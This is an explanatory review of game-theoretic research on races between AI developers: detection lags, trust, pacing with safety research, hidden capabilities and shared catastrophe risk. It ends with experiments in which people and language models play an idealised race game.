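In another example from the paper, the hazard is 100% a year, which means about a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Each firm's development raises its own profit by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%, and both firms discount the future at 10% a year. Stopping immediately is best for both and worth ten years of current profit to each, compared with 1.18 years for racing until disaster.

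| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first, in years of profit |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 month | 9.06 |
| 1 year | 4.68 |
| 5 years | 1.94 |
| 15 years | 1.18 |
| 30 years | 0.96 |

If the lag averages more than 15 years, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears otherwise does better to race too. Both firms racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, but so is both stopping at once.

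The critical lag of fifteen years depends heavily on the firms' patience. It equals (λ − *a* + *b*)/(*ra*), where *a* is the growth in profit from a firm's own development and *b* is the loss from its rival's. If the firms discounted the future at 100% a year, perhaps because they might run out of money, the critical lag would fall to 18 months.

When detection is faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather the other stopped first. With an average lag of a month, stopping first is worth 9.06 years of profit, while a firm whose rival has just stopped gets 9.60 by racing on until it finds out. The firms are in a war of attrition, in which each may hold out for a while. Unlike the contests over a fixed prize, this one gets shorter as reactions get faster, because the extra profit from stopping second lasts only as long as the detection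 lag, while each month of joint racing costs both firms as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough and the firms keep hurting each other's profits, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### When faster detection backfires

The analysis so far assumes that each firm is sure its rival would stop if stopping made sense. A firm might instead be facing a rival that will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh use "trust" to mean the chance that the rival would be willing to stop.

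Two sensible firms can agree to stop racing on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Agreeing on a date creates a new temptation to keep racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped. The table uses the same figures as before, with only about an 8% chance that the rival is sensible. The second column assumes that a sensible rival stops on the agreed date.

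| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.18 |

When proof takes four years to arrive, waiting for it is too dangerous, so a sensible firm keeps to the agreed date. Without an agreement, neither firm will stop first. Both stopping and racing are equilibria in this situation, called the zone of intermediate trust.

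When proof takes a year, each firm would rather wait for it before stopping, so the agreement fails. Stopping first still leaves a firm worse off than racing. Every equilibrium is now a race that ends in disaster, which puts the firms in the zone of low trust. They trust each other as much as before, but that level of trust can no longer sustain the agreement.

With a reaction lag of one month, stopping first is better for a firm than racing, because a sensible rival would soon stop too. In this high-trust zone, the chance that two sensible firms both race forever is at most 38%.

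In this example, faster detection does harm when it cuts the lag to less than about 2.3 years, but helps once the lag is below about seven months. The harmful range depends on very low trust. If each firm gave the other a 50% chance of being sensible, it would benefit from stopping first at any lag under about seven years, and the harmful range would disappear. If that chance were below about 5%, every equilibrium would be a race, however short the lag.

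### Pausing and catching up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms pause and restart, as real companies can, by having each choose any speed from zero to some maximum at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed below that maximum. There is no danger while safety research can handle the most capable system. Once that system exceeds what safety research can handle, the danger continues until safety research catches up, even if firms pause.

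Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. In the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other stay on the safety line and advance only as fast as it does. If they are slightly past the line, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far past it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

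Let full-speed development raise a firm's own profit at a rate *a* and lower its rival's at a rate *b*, and let safety advance at a share *s* of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*). A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *s*)*a*. These two figures divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*), the extra growth is worth the risk to both firms. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
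- Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone.
- Above (1 − *s*)*a*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a leader at the safety line would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival kept racing.

(If the hazard rises as firms move further past the line, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

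Suppose that *a* is 20% a year, *b* is 10%, safety advances at half of full speed and the firms discount the future at 30% a year. The boundaries between the regions are then at hazards of 5% and 10% a year. Pacing firms' profits grow by 5% a year, so pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or four years of current profit. Racing firms' profits grow by 10% a year, so at a hazard of 9% a year, racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.45 years of current profit.

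Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the regions would meet at 2.5% and 5%.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. To study the effect of this practice, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability stays hidden from rivals for a fixed time before deployment, and that it earns money and creates risk only once it is deployed.

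If a firm secretly switches from pacing to racing, its rival can respond only after the lag. In the example, a two-year lag lets the firm build a lead equal to a year of full-speed development. The rival then races too but never catches up, and until disaster strikes, the lead keeps the first firm's profits about 10% higher than in a level race. The table shows the longest lag at which fear of the other firm racing in response can keep both firms pacing.

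| Hazard past the safety line | Value of racing, in years of profit | Value of pacing | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.17 | 4 | pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% a year | 3.85 | 4 | 10.5 months |
| 7% a year | 3.70 | 4 | 2.0 years |
| 8% a year | 3.57 | 4 | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 4 | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year | 3.33 | 4 | any lag |

Transparency about internal capabilities therefore matters only at the hazard levels in the middle of the table. Cutting the lag from a year to a month makes pacing possible at a hazard of 6%, but even immediate disclosure would not make it possible at 4%, because the firms prefer racing together to pacing together.

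Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency can't slow firms down unless something else leads each to expect the other to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track a company's internal progress and report it before deployment.

In the model, a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it, which probably makes secrecy look more tempting than it is. If the system could cause a disaster while the company was still using it internally, racing ahead in secret would bring the risk before the profit.

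### A catastrophe that does not deter

In both models, a greater hazard gives firms more reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two rival countries or companies are each close to deploying artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy takes nearly everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

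Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *p* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* for the leader;
- −(1 − *p*)*D* for the follower.

As in other preemption games, the first side deploys as soon as leading pays as much as following. A catastrophe harms both sides equally, so it cancels out of this comparison, and the first side deploys once *V* reaches *I*/*p*. For example, with invented values of 10 for *I* and 50% for *p*, it deploys once *V* reaches 20.

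| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Value at which racing sides deploy | Value at which the leader expects to break even | Value at which both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", because a side that deploys there expects to lose by doing so. The region is wider when the potential catastrophe is worse.

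The result depends on what happens if one side waits. Suppose the system is worth 60 and a catastrophe would cost 100. The leader then expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead than follow. But if neither deployed, neither would lose anything, so a side that expected its rival to wait would do better to wait as well. Tan rules this out by assuming that the rival will accelerate regardless. If one side waits, the other still deploys, and the system is just as dangerous.

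In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops may lead its rival to stop, which removes the danger. When their firms face a rival that is certain never to stop, they race too. In the earlier example, stopping against such a rival is worth 0.74 years of profit and racing is worth 1.18. So the two approaches disagree mainly about whether a rival would respond to restraint, and Tan's model assumes it would not. Tan points out that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that a large enough risk can sustain cooperation when both sides can choose whether to race at all.

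The same assumption separates Tan's model from nuclear deterrence. A country that waits survives if nobody attacks, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the figures above and a loss of 100 from catastrophe, a first strike would have to be worth 120 instead of 20.

A larger potential catastrophe can even speed up deployment if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 50% and the rival's at 40%. With *D* at 100, deploying first has an extra expected benefit of 10, which cancels the cost of deployment. The developer would then deploy a system of any positive value to keep its rival from going first. Both developers will hurry if each thinks its own system is safer.

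A greater danger can also prolong a race between firms that do respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant of *Racing to Ruin* in which the risk continues after both firms have stopped. Firms then compare the growth in profit with the growth in risk. If the risk is already high but no longer rising, stopping does little to protect them.

Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs instead of the reaction times. One requires a developer to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To delay deployment until both sides together break even, the leader's penalty would have to be twice the loss one side suffers in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe but argues that smaller deposits would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss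 of 100, the loser of the race would have to receive about 45% of the prize.

Better monitoring has mixed effects here too. A developer can take its time if it has proof that its rival is years from deployment, but proof that the rival is about to deploy can make the developer rush out an unsafe system first.

### How much a contest might speed things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how fast and how dangerous a race between three AI companies would be. The companies divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on better models. They start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and aim for AI that beats top experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance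 would be about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research, then used the model to estimate why they would go so fast. At racing speed, an extra month of delay would lower the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would justify accepting only about 0.75 points of extra hazard to save a month, so the contest for the prize has to account for the rest. The contest's share of the catastrophe risk is less clear. Gan's average estimate is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

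Each company in this model chooses its research effort once, so faster reactions can't help. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. But if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk added by its own research, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Immediate publication goes much further than letting an evaluator watch a company's progress, which only reveals a lead to rivals. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that their publications also reach foreign competitors.

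In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk through more safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

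### People in an idealised race

Researchers can't experiment on real AI companies, so they have had people and language models play simplified races. These games build on Han and colleagues' 2020 model of an "idealised AI race" between safe and unsafe developers.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe development earned 1 and 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

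The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But the winner, or both players after a tie, could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

These are a player's average earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds:

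| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a player who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize, so even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe round yields a very high payoff if the opponent doesn't respond. If the race hasn't already ended, the opponent can respond one round later, which gives an inertia of about 0.11.

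Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people played more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and whether people's general attitude to risk predicted their choices. They found no clear evidence of either. They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. When a player was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

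The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. These patterns come from a search conducted after the planned tests had failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

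### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how language models played the same game. Seven models played against copies of themselves, with 60 records of play per model. The researchers compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
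|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Averages hide much of the difference. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People's choices varied much more at every level of risk. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven typical patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

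The models also differed in how much they responded to each other. An opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next. It was about as important for Claude Sonnet 5 but hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano. This could limit what faster reactions achieve, since a quick response can't deter an agent that barely reacts to it.

It is hard to know how well the models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. In a separate test, showing a model the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%.

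Instructions had a far larger effect. In the models tested this way, replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive with the most daring one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, barely predicted how they played. A developer's choice of prompt could therefore matter more than the structure of the race.

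Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding players. Both the human and the language-model races kept the reaction lag at one round and showed every past move accurately, so they can't test what Fudenberg and Koh's models predict about slow detection or hidden progress.
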